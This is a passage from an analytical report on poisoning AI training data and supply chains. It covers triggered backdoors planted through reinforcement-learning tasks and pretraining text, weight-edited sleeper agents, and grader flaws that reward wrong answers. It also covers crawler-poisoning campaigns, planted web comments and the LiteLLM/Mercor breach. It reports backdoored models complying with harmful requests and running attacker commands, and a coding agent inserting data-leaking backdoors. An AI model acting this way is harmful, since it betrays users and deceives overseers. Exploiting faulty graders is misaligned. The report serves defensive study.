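The attacker words the extra tasks so that an attempt earns the reward for complying with a harmful request but not for refusing it. If only one attempt in a group complies, the usual training update reinforces that attempt, as it would a single false pass. When a user includes the trigger, the finished model helps with requests it would otherwise refuse.

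Guo and colleagues added 200 such tasks to each of three training sets: 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science problems and 10,000 programming problems. They trained five models with GRPO, making five passes through the data with eight attempts per task, so the poisoned tasks produced 8,000 graded attempts in each run. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered when the trigger was present, with the range across the three subjects.

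| Model | Before training | After clean tasks only | After clean tasks plus 200 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 13.0–13.5% | 71.6–74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 15.2–15.6% | 61.9–67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1% | 10.8–11.2% | 60.5–64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 25.7–25.8% | 67.1–73.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7–11.5% | 72.9–76.3% |

On average, the rate rose by 55 percentage points, from 14% to 69%. The paper's abstract reports an average safety loss of 73%, which is larger than any single gap in these results, so the table is the better guide.

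A developer watching ordinary scores would not have noticed the poisoning. In all 15 comparisons, the poisoned model's accuracy on its subject was within 1.4 points of the same model trained on clean tasks. Its safety score without the trigger fell by at most 5.5 points (Llama on mathematics), but clean training alone lowered that score by 5.0. These comparisons are more convincing than those in the environment-poisoning study by Boisvert and colleagues, because each used a cleanly trained model as the control.

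The number of poisoned tasks mattered much more than their share. Models trained only on the 200 poisoned tasks reached 59% to 77%, so thousands of clean problems barely diluted the effect. *SilentCall* found the same pattern for imitation training. Guo and colleagues conclude that 200 samples are enough regardless of dataset size, but their largest dataset had only 13,000 tasks. It is untested whether 200 would still be enough in a dataset ten times larger.

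They also compared this backdoor with one planted by fine-tuning on written examples. Fine-tuning was more efficient, needing only about 50 examples for a similar effect, but the reinforcement learning backdoor carried over better to unfamiliar kinds of harmful request. In a test on Qwen2.5 3B with 200 samples for each method, it worked on 81.9% of such requests, taken from one benchmark for agents and another for code generation, compared with 38.9% for the fine-tuned backdoor. Under two defences designed to remove or suppress backdoors, the fine-tuned version dropped to 28.5% and 23.5%, while the reinforcement learning version stayed at 57.0% and 61.0%. The researchers think that fine-tuning makes a model memorise particular pairs of request and response, whereas reinforcement learning changes how it decides. The results fit that explanation, but they come from one small model.

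Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's trigger is easier to find than a word or phrase would be, because it is a long set of instructions. They tested four defences that act on the finished model or its use, but none that screens the task texts before training. Such screening seems the obvious place to start, since lengthy instructions and a harmful request look out of place in a mathematics problem.

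Reading a random sample of tasks would catch this in a small collection but not in a large one. Suppose a reviewer recognises a poisoned task on sight and reads 100 tasks. If 200 of 8,200 tasks are poisoned, the chance of missing every one is about 8%. If 200 of 100,000 are poisoned, it is about 82%. If the effect depends on the number of poisoned tasks rather than their share, a larger collection makes them harder to find without requiring the attacker to add more, and the developer needs to search all of it by machine.

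An outsider who supplies the tests as well as the tasks can reward harmful behaviour directly. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), researchers gave poisoned programming benchmarks to coding agents that rewrite their own software to get better scores. In one version, solutions passed only if they contained a backdoor that could leak data. Under these tests, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b never developed a tool for writing such code, and Qwen3.5-397B did so in one of two runs. But the best-scoring agent, which a team selecting by benchmark score would have chosen, then put the backdoor into 12 of 30 solutions to new tasks.

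### A training partner from outside

Research on tampered environments is older than language-model agents. In a 2021 paper at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, Xu and colleagues steered a learner towards a behaviour they had chosen by slightly changing how its environment responded to its actions. A 2022 follow-up dropped the assumption that the attacker knows how the environment or the learner works. *SleeperNets*, by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), planted backdoors by altering a small part of a learner's observations and rewards.

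All of these attackers could change the environment or the training signal directly. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, studies an attacker with much less access. Developers often download ready-made agents for their own system to practise with or against, and the attacker supplies one of these. The supplied agent takes only legitimate actions and never reads or writes the learner's parameters, observations or rewards, but it chooses its actions so that the learner is rewarded for bad habits in certain situations.

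The attack corrupted 3% of the training experience. At its most effective, it made the learner take the attacker's chosen action more than 90% of the time when the trigger appeared, and it cut the learner's average return (total reward per episode) by 80%.

The 3% figure comes from a classic reinforcement learning setting in which the learner is not a language model, so it is not an estimate for an agent that books flights or fixes code. Language models do increasingly train with partners, though. Barber and Denain report growing interest in environments where the agent holds a long exchange with a user, and in practice another model often plays that user, as in τ-Bench. If a supplier provides the simulated user, an outsider controls its replies, which are part of what the agent observes. A simulated customer that became easier to satisfy whenever the agent took a particular shortcut would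 teach the agent to take it, even if nobody had tampered with the grader. It would be worth running that experiment on a language model.

### What a training log cannot show

After an incident or before a release, a developer will want to check the training records for problems. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the records alone don't help detect one important type of fault.

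They consider a grader that accepts every correct answer but also accepts some wrong ones. Let p_G be the probability that the model gives a correct answer and p_H the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the grader accepts. The average reward is

p = p_G + p_H

Training pushes p up and is indifferent to how it divides between the two parts. Let q = p_H / p be the wrong share of the accepted answers. If p rises from 0.50 to 0.70 while q rises from 0.20 to 0.50, then correctness, which equals p(1 − q), falls from 0.40 to 0.35. The reward curve looks healthy the whole time. In general, correctness falls whenever the loss from the growing wrong share exceeds the gain from more frequent acceptance:

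p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start of training can determine whether correctness improves or declines. Moya and colleagues tested starting shares of 10%, 30% and 50% in a simplified learning problem. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout. One reason is that the more often a wrong answer earns the reward, the more it contributes to the next update.

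The training log can't reveal whether the grader accepts wrong answers. Suppose two training runs have the same tasks, model, grader and settings, but every answer the grader accepts is correct in the first run, while some are wrong in the second. Correctness affects training only through the grader, which gives the same verdicts in both runs, so the model receives the same updates and the log's contents have the same distribution. Any alarm based only on the log must therefore go off equally often in both runs.

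This holds even if the log contains every prompt, response, verdict and gradient and all the model's parameters. Moya and colleagues prove two further limits. Even when an auditor knows that some accepted answers are wrong, no method that uses only the log is guaranteed to identify them. No automatic correction based on the log is guaranteed to reduce the wrong answers without also reducing the right ones.

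Logs are still useful because they preserve answers that can be checked independently. The theorem covers an auditor who knows nothing about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. A mathematician who works through a logged problem, or a second grader that fails in different ways from the first, can provide further information about correctness. Without such information, an auditor can't conclude that a run is clean just because its reward curves, acceptance rates or update sizes look normal. A sudden shift to very short answers may be a good warning sign, but only if the auditor has some outside reason to associate short answers with cheating.

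The result also assumes that the grader never changes. If an intruder altered a grader halfway through a run, the log might show it accepting an answer it had earlier rejected. A grader that was already faulty when the supplier delivered it leaves no such inconsistency, and buyers of environments have most reason to worry about this case.

Moya and colleagues tested a remedy that combines training with audits. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to a set of rules, using a grader that checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also contained a wrong answer with the right ending, so the model could pass by copying it. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They then repeated the training with audits that revealed whether an accepted answer was correct, and used the results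 to push the model away from the errors. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of accepted answers raised it to 95.2%.

Auditing a quarter of accepted attempts would be a lot of work in a real run. The mathematics run in *Backdoors in RLVR* involved 328,000 attempts, so if the grader had accepted half of them, there would have been 41,000 to audit. People can't check that many carefully, so a second automatic grader would have to do most of the audits. The conditions in the experiment also favoured auditing, because every audit was correct and wrong answers were common from the start. A random audit will find few examples of a fault that affects one task in a thousand.

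An auditor also has to decide what counts as correct. The poisoned attempts that Guo and colleagues' grader rewarded gave the right answer to the question it was checking, so an auditor who only rechecked the mathematics would have approved every one. To catch that attack, an auditor has to read the whole response and judge whether a developer would want the model to produce it.

### Bought datasets and models

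Some developers buy or download the products of someone else's training instead of the tasks. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents by Microsoft's security researchers, finds that either a poisoned dataset used after pretraining or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. This is more serious for coding agents than for chat models because coding agents run commands as part of their normal work.

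A checkpoint can carry a backdoor that did not come from its training data, so checking the data would not reveal it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to give a capable agent model a hidden harmful behaviour. It also reports that frontier AI agents can identify the unusual edits in the weights. This is encouraging for anyone who downloads open models, although an attacker who knows about the test may look for edits that are harder to spot.

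Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not seen the weight-editing technique used outside research. None of the market reports and attack studies discussed here describes a real case of someone deliberately poisoning a supplier's environment. Intruders have breached at least one supplier, Mercor, but that does not by itself mean they altered the tasks it sells.

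The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. A backdoor stays inactive until someone uses the trigger, most of the contracts are confidential, and an AI company that found a poisoned task would have little reason to announce it. But a start-up with three customers would risk its whole business by poisoning its own product. A contractor who has a grudge or has taken a bribe, or an outsider with a stolen password, seems a more likely culprit than the supplier itself.

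## Web pages written to be scraped

A website owner can feed corrupted data to an AI company without a supplier's contract or an intruder's password, because AI companies send crawlers, programs that fetch and copy web pages, to public sites uninvited. In January 2026 an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks site owners to give these crawlers corrupted material.

Futurism, citing the technology news site The Register, reports that the material is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The project produces it in practically unlimited amounts, and site owners can hide links to it in their pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools for sabotaging AI training data, describes a second method, in which a site recognises a crawler's request and forwards it to the project's server. The same page would look normal in a browser, so a developer couldn't find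 the problem by visiting the site.

A single anonymous source told The Register that the group's members work for major US AI companies. Whether this is true matters little, because neither method requires inside knowledge.

Poison Fountain is an unusual case of tampering because site owners are entitled to change their own pages and have never promised AI companies working code. But the campaign's purpose is to alter the companies' training data, which nobody authorised the owners to do.

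### Reasons and objections

The organisers say they want to damage AI systems because they agree with the warning of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They don't believe regulation can solve the problem, because the technology has already spread around the world, and the insider told The Register that "what's left is weapons."

Others who poison data are more concerned with how AI companies obtained it. An article from The Conversation, republished by Stuff (2026), presents data poisoning as a modern form of civil disobedience. It compares the practice to the Alabama bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back, and to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes. The Poison Fountain campaign is more like the salting than the boycott, which was done openly, because it works only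 if a company doesn't notice that it has collected poisoned data.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* raises two objections to the campaign. The first is that AI companies, the campaign's main targets, filter and clean their data, which makes their commercial models hard to poison. The second is that the damage may instead fall on hospitals, banks and government agencies, and on the people they serve, because these institutions often use models trained on narrower datasets with fewer security checks.

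The organisers' method also doesn't clearly address their reason for acting. A model that writes buggy code is less useful but not clearly less dangerous, and people may run the code anyway. A supporter could reply that the real aim is to make AI more expensive to build by forcing companies to spend more on cleaning their data. That reply is reasonable, but it holds only if many sites take part and the material is hard to filter out. Futurism considered both conditions uncertain when the project launched.

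### How a page gets into a training set

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already put chosen material into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do this.

Researchers found two ways to tamper with training data taken from the web. The first involved image datasets published as lists of web addresses. Each developer downloaded the images later, by which time some of the domain names had expired and anyone could buy them. For $60, the researchers could have taken over 0.01% of either of two popular datasets. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied. The second involved Wikipedia, which releases copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker can make a false edit just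 before the copying, leaving volunteers too little time to revert it.

Six of the ten datasets have since adopted content hashes, which show whether a file has changed since it was first listed. Hashes would not stop Poison Fountain, because its material is already corrupt when the crawler first arrives.

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is the main source of training text for language models. It supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open dataset, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Developers filter this text heavily before training, but earlier studies of poisoning mostly ignored that step. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much planted text would survive the filtering if the attacker owned no websites and could only post comments on other people's.

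The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

The team looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found them on 3.4%. They didn't post anything on real sites. Instead, they took the stored pages and replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The pages then went through the filters used for Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of them, language checks passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% survived all three. The result is

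0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters did little to single out the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the researchers don't consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted text. This makes sense because the filters evaluate whole pages, and one comment rarely changes the result.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share than the 0.067% of Dolma 3 documents that come from Wikipedia. That comparison is a little misleading, since an attacker would have to comment on every page with a comment section to reach 0.13%. The first factor is probably also too high, because many sites block automated comments and the team counted pages that display comments, whether or not a stranger could have posted there. The other two factors come from a single open pipeline, and the leading companies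 may filter differently.

Whether planted text reaches the training data also depends on the kind of text. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In one test, rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted false claims kept their meaning. Planted advertisements never reached the rewriting step, because their text doesn't appear in the version of a page that Common Crawl saves.

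*Anti-AI in the Wild* applies the same kind of test to Poison Fountain itself, running the project's output through four published filtering pipelines, three for prose and one for code. It also tests pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in machine-generated text, and samples from three published poisoning attacks. For comparison, it uses both curated datasets and raw pages from six 2026 releases of Common Crawl. The raw pages are important because most ordinary pages fail these filters too, so a low survival rate for the poisoned text would mean little by itself. Both of the study's measures concern whether filtering removes the text, so they can't establish that a model trained on the surviving text would write worse code. None of the accounts of Poison Fountain discussed here identifies a model that does so.

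### The Pravda network

State propaganda is a larger test of whether planted pages reach models. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that have used AI tools to publish millions of items. The Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, concludes in *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) that the network almost certainly exists to influence language models. The lab counted about 40,000 of the network's English-language items in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The number grew partly because the sites give crawlers a directory of their pages.

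A single release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 items were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it. That share is negligible for most subjects, but it could matter for a story that few other outlets cover, because the training data might contain little that contradicts the Russian version.

A page in the archive may not end up in a training set. If Pravda pages passed Dolma 3's filters at the rate Graf and colleagues found for pages with comments, only two or three thousand would remain. The developer of a closed model could check the training data, but outsiders have to look for indirect evidence.

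DFRLab looked for such evidence by giving a model the opening of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. It used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model that had not yet gone through the training that turns a model into a chatbot. This model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material, so the lab couldn't test for Pravda content at all. It tested older propaganda instead:

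- The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
- The model did not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
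- Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, also failed to appear. Their sites load the text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive holds empty pages.

The RT result is good evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in Meta's training data. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it to mean that archiving a page doesn't guarantee its inclusion in training data, which is surely true, but a model can also train on a page without memorising it. Even a model that completes RT's text when given the first sentence may describe the story to a user as false, and DFRLab did not test how a finished chatbot answers questions about the laboratories.

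DFRLab's prediction that Pravda content will "almost certainly" skew future models is therefore too confident. Its claim that retraining from scratch is the only remedy for poisoned training is too pessimistic as a general rule, because ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. The lab's advice to audit Common Crawl before training is still sound, especially for smaller developers and makers of open models, who rely most on public archives and tend to filter them less.

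### The 250-document result

DFRLab supports its warning with a finding that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise a model. The finding comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The finding concerns a much simpler behaviour than spreading propaganda.

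The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more data, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's data. Each document contained some normal text, a trigger and then random gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and repeated each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

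The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 means visibly degraded text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model.

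Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If a fixed number is enough, a larger dataset instead gives the attacker more places to put the same 250 documents. The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and in a Llama model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning test, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* and *Backdoors in RLVR* later reported results consistent with this.

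The result has important limits. The largest model was small by current standards, and the pretraining backdoors only made models produce gibberish or German. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In its summary, Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training set, rather than the number of pages required.

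Graf and colleagues combine the two studies. At a 0.13% inclusion rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try to post comments on about 190,000 web pages, most of which have no comment section. They think an attacker could do this with automated commenting. However, the poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of a 37-word comment. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant a backdoor, so the number of pages needed could be much higher.

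### Backdoors that reach agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examines how later training affects a poisoned model. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data, in three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with GRPO. They wanted the backdoor to make the agent produce a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

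The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that could already exist on the victim's computer, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant anything after the model's release. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

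| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training barely affected the strongest backdoor, whose success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Models trained without poison never issued the command. Without the trigger, poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

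These results came from documents written like changelogs or technical manuals, which state the connection between the trigger and the command in ordinary prose. Imitation conversations between a user and an agent were much less effective, reaching 3.2% with the file path and zero with the rare string in the largest model. The researchers suggest that the model learns the prose as a fact, which later training never corrects, and the conversations as a pattern of response, which later training overwrites. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out of web text, because a fake manual looks more like a normal page than a fake conversation does.

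The 92.7% figure counts a success when any of 32 attempts works. That is reasonable for an agent that many people use many times, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. A success rate of only about 8% per attempt could produce the same score.

The dose was also large, at 0.1% of the data or about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. The team tried smaller amounts with the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model, using one run for each. The success rate was 20.0% at the full dose, 0.8% at a tenth of it and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. A backdoor that works on 1.4% of prompts over 32 attempts is still a security problem if millions of people use the agent. But the two studies do not together show that 250 web pages can take over an agent.

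Graf and colleagues found that later training removed much more of the planted effect. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%, where 50% is neutral. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, it was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. Larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning, with the smallest keeping about 40% and the two largest less than 15%, whereas the agent backdoors were stronger in larger models.

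The trigger most likely explains the difference. Clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so further training is less likely to change the backdoor. A preference between companies can influence any answer about them, so general training in how to answer may shift it. The studies also used different models, training stages and measures, and neither tested a model with more than 4 billion parameters. A useful test would be to plant both kinds of poison in the same model and see which survives.

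Poison Fountain distributes many different bugs in the hope of making models worse in general, whereas each of these experiments repeated one lesson hundreds or thousands of times. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random noise but can learn a specific mistake from a tiny amount of targeted data. Unless the bugs share a pattern, they probably behave more like noise, and a larger supply of good code would dilute them. Coding models are also trained with reinforcement learning that uses tests to grade their code, which discourages any bug the tests catch. The campaign could still do harm if enough sites joined, but the 250-document result is poor evidence that it will.

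### Effects through live search

A false web page can also affect an AI system without entering its training data, because many chatbots search the web before answering and rely on what they find. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, the chatbots must have found the page by searching, since pretraining takes far longer than that.

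In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from J.D. Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blames this partly on Reddit activists, who had been posting the Vance story to mislead AI models, and partly on the AI's mistakes in combining sources. DuckDuckGo uses models from several outside companies, and nothing in the incident suggests that any of these models had learned the story in training.

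The simplest way to tell the two effects apart is to ask the same model the same question with search turned off. If the false answer disappears, it came from the search results, and the operator can fix it by blocking the site. If the answer remains, the model may have learned it in training, although it could also have made it up. Dates help too, since a model can't have learned from a page that appeared after its training data was collected. Earlier investigations found Pravda articles in chatbots' search results. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that the network has affected any model's weights.

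This distinction is less clear for agents that search the web during training, because a page they find can change the model's weights without going through a pretraining filter. Blocking the site afterwards doesn't reverse the change.

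## The LiteLLM compromise and the breach at Mercor

A tampered software package runs on the developer's own machines and can copy or change files there with no model involved, whereas a false web page does nothing until a model or an agent reads it. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs call AI models from many companies through one interface. The victims included the training-data supplier Mercor. The attackers stole credentials and data, and the published findings mention no changes to training material.

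### How a package registry works

Most programs rely on libraries that other people wrote. These libraries are called *dependencies*, and they have dependencies of their own, so installing one can bring in dozens more that the programmer has never heard of.

A registry such as PyPI stores every version of each package. To publish a new version, a maintainer logs in with a credential, which may be a password or a secret key used by an automated system. The registry makes the new version available immediately, without requiring a review. When someone installs a package, an installer program normally downloads the newest version that meets the requirements.

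The package's author can then run code on that person's machine in several ways. Some packages run a setup script during installation, and a library's main code runs when a program loads it. Python also lets a package add a file that runs every time Python starts, even for a program that never uses the package. The code usually has the same permissions as the person or system that started it, so it can read their files and use their passwords.

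A developer can avoid surprise updates by *pinning* a dependency, which means naming one exact version, but few do this for LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and 88% of them would have accepted the malicious versions. Most set only a minimum version, and 12% set no limit.

Fewer installations were exposed than that figure suggests. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version. Lock files probably protected many of the others. A lock file records the exact version of everything a program uses, so a new release has no effect until someone updates the file.

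### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for security weaknesses. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign, which it attributes to a group called TeamPCP:

| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| March 19 | Published a malicious version of Trivy |
| March 20–22 | Released a self-spreading program that stole publishing credentials for npm packages and republished those packages with malware |
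| March 23 | Tampered with developer tools from the security company Checkmarx |
| March 24 | Published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI |
| March 27 | Published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a telephone library, on PyPI |

The attackers used credentials from one break-in to carry out the next. Many projects run Trivy through a ready-made component whose versions have labels. The attackers moved 76 of its 77 labels to malicious code, so even projects that specified an old version by its label could get the new malware. Specifying the component by its hash would have prevented this.

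LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes its software automatically, ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer describe three weaknesses that they think let the attackers in (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Their team had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the build system picked up a compromised one. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were long-lived. And because every step of the build shared one workspace, Trivy could read those credentials although it did not need them.

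The attackers then uploaded their versions straight to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they bypassed the project's normal release process and never changed the source code on GitHub. A user who read that code before installing the library would have found nothing wrong.

The malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's server component, but in version 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started. It collected passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. It also installed a hidden program that kept checking for more software to run.

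Some people ran the malware in programs where they had not chosen to use LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the malware after a plugin in the code editor Cursor pulled in LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. A bug made the malware launch copies of itself until the computer crashed, and an engineer investigated the crash with the help of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Without the bug, the malware could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

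### When it happened and how long it lasted

Some press accounts give the wrong date for the malicious LiteLLM releases. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) puts them on March 27 and reports that an early lawsuit against Mercor does too. Datadog and LiteLLM both give March 24. Coopersmith's warning to a public security mailing list, *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026), is also dated March 24, which rules out the later date. The press may have confused LiteLLM with Telnyx.

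Estimates of how long the compromised LiteLLM versions were available vary. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch says 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. PyPI's report gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figures are the most credible, because its staff quarantined the package. They received the first report of malware 79 minutes after the upload. If the shorter estimates were right, the package would already have been gone by then. The download records also fit PyPI's figures. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) counts 102,293 downloads of one version and 16,846 of the other, or 119,139 in total.

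The discrepancy matters because a company that searched its records only for the first 46 minutes would have covered about 40% of the downloads. A local cache could also have kept supplying a malicious version after PyPI had removed it. But the number of downloads may exceed the number of victims, since one automated system can download the same package many times.

### What the intruder took from Mercor

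Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), it was the first organisation to officially acknowledge that the campaign had led to a breach of its systems.

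Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts in June, says the intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to March 30 and downloaded data. PyPI quarantined the malicious packages on March 24, but removing a package from a registry doesn't cancel the credentials it has already stolen or delete a hidden program from a victim's computer. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, though the intruder could have copied a great deal in nearly a week.

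It is still unclear how much data the intruder copied. A group calling itself Lapsus$, the name of a well-known extortion gang, claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, based on court filings and the hackers' own claims. The group published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the group had some real data, but they don't establish how much. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* gives the claim as hundreds of gigabytes, and Mercor's published findings include no figure. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, although security researchers think it had begun working with TeamPCP.

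Mercor's customers also worried that the data might reveal how they train their models. The Next Web, citing Wired, says the breach may have exposed their methods for selecting and labelling data. According to Nolan, reports that customers' datasets and secret projects were compromised are unconfirmed. In a statement on its completed investigation, Mercor (2026) says the effect on customer information was "very limited" because many customers use their own platforms for the work. It also says the breach affected sensitive information for only a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts, and that it has no evidence of fraud involving that information. Outside forensic experts assisted with the investigation, but Mercor has published only a short summary, and the lawsuits against it give it reason to present the findings favourably.

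Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated its possible exposure but let its projects continue. Meta later said it had ended the relationship after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's claim in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

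The breach does not seem to have harmed Mercor's prospects much. By July the company had bought Deeptune, an AI-training start-up, and was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). A supplier that can lose a customer as large as Meta and still negotiate a doubled valuation faces only modest commercial pressure to avoid another breach.

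In August, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they believe to be members of TeamPCP (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Police estimate that the wider campaign may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations and led to the theft of over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data (iTnews, *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*, 2026). Because 300 gigabytes is a minimum, it doesn't disprove Lapsus$'s claim to have taken far more from Mercor alone. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives a higher estimate of 2,500 organisations for LiteLLM alone, but it includes organisations whose credentials may have been exposed without a confirmed theft.

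### Earlier attacks and a second one on LiteLLM

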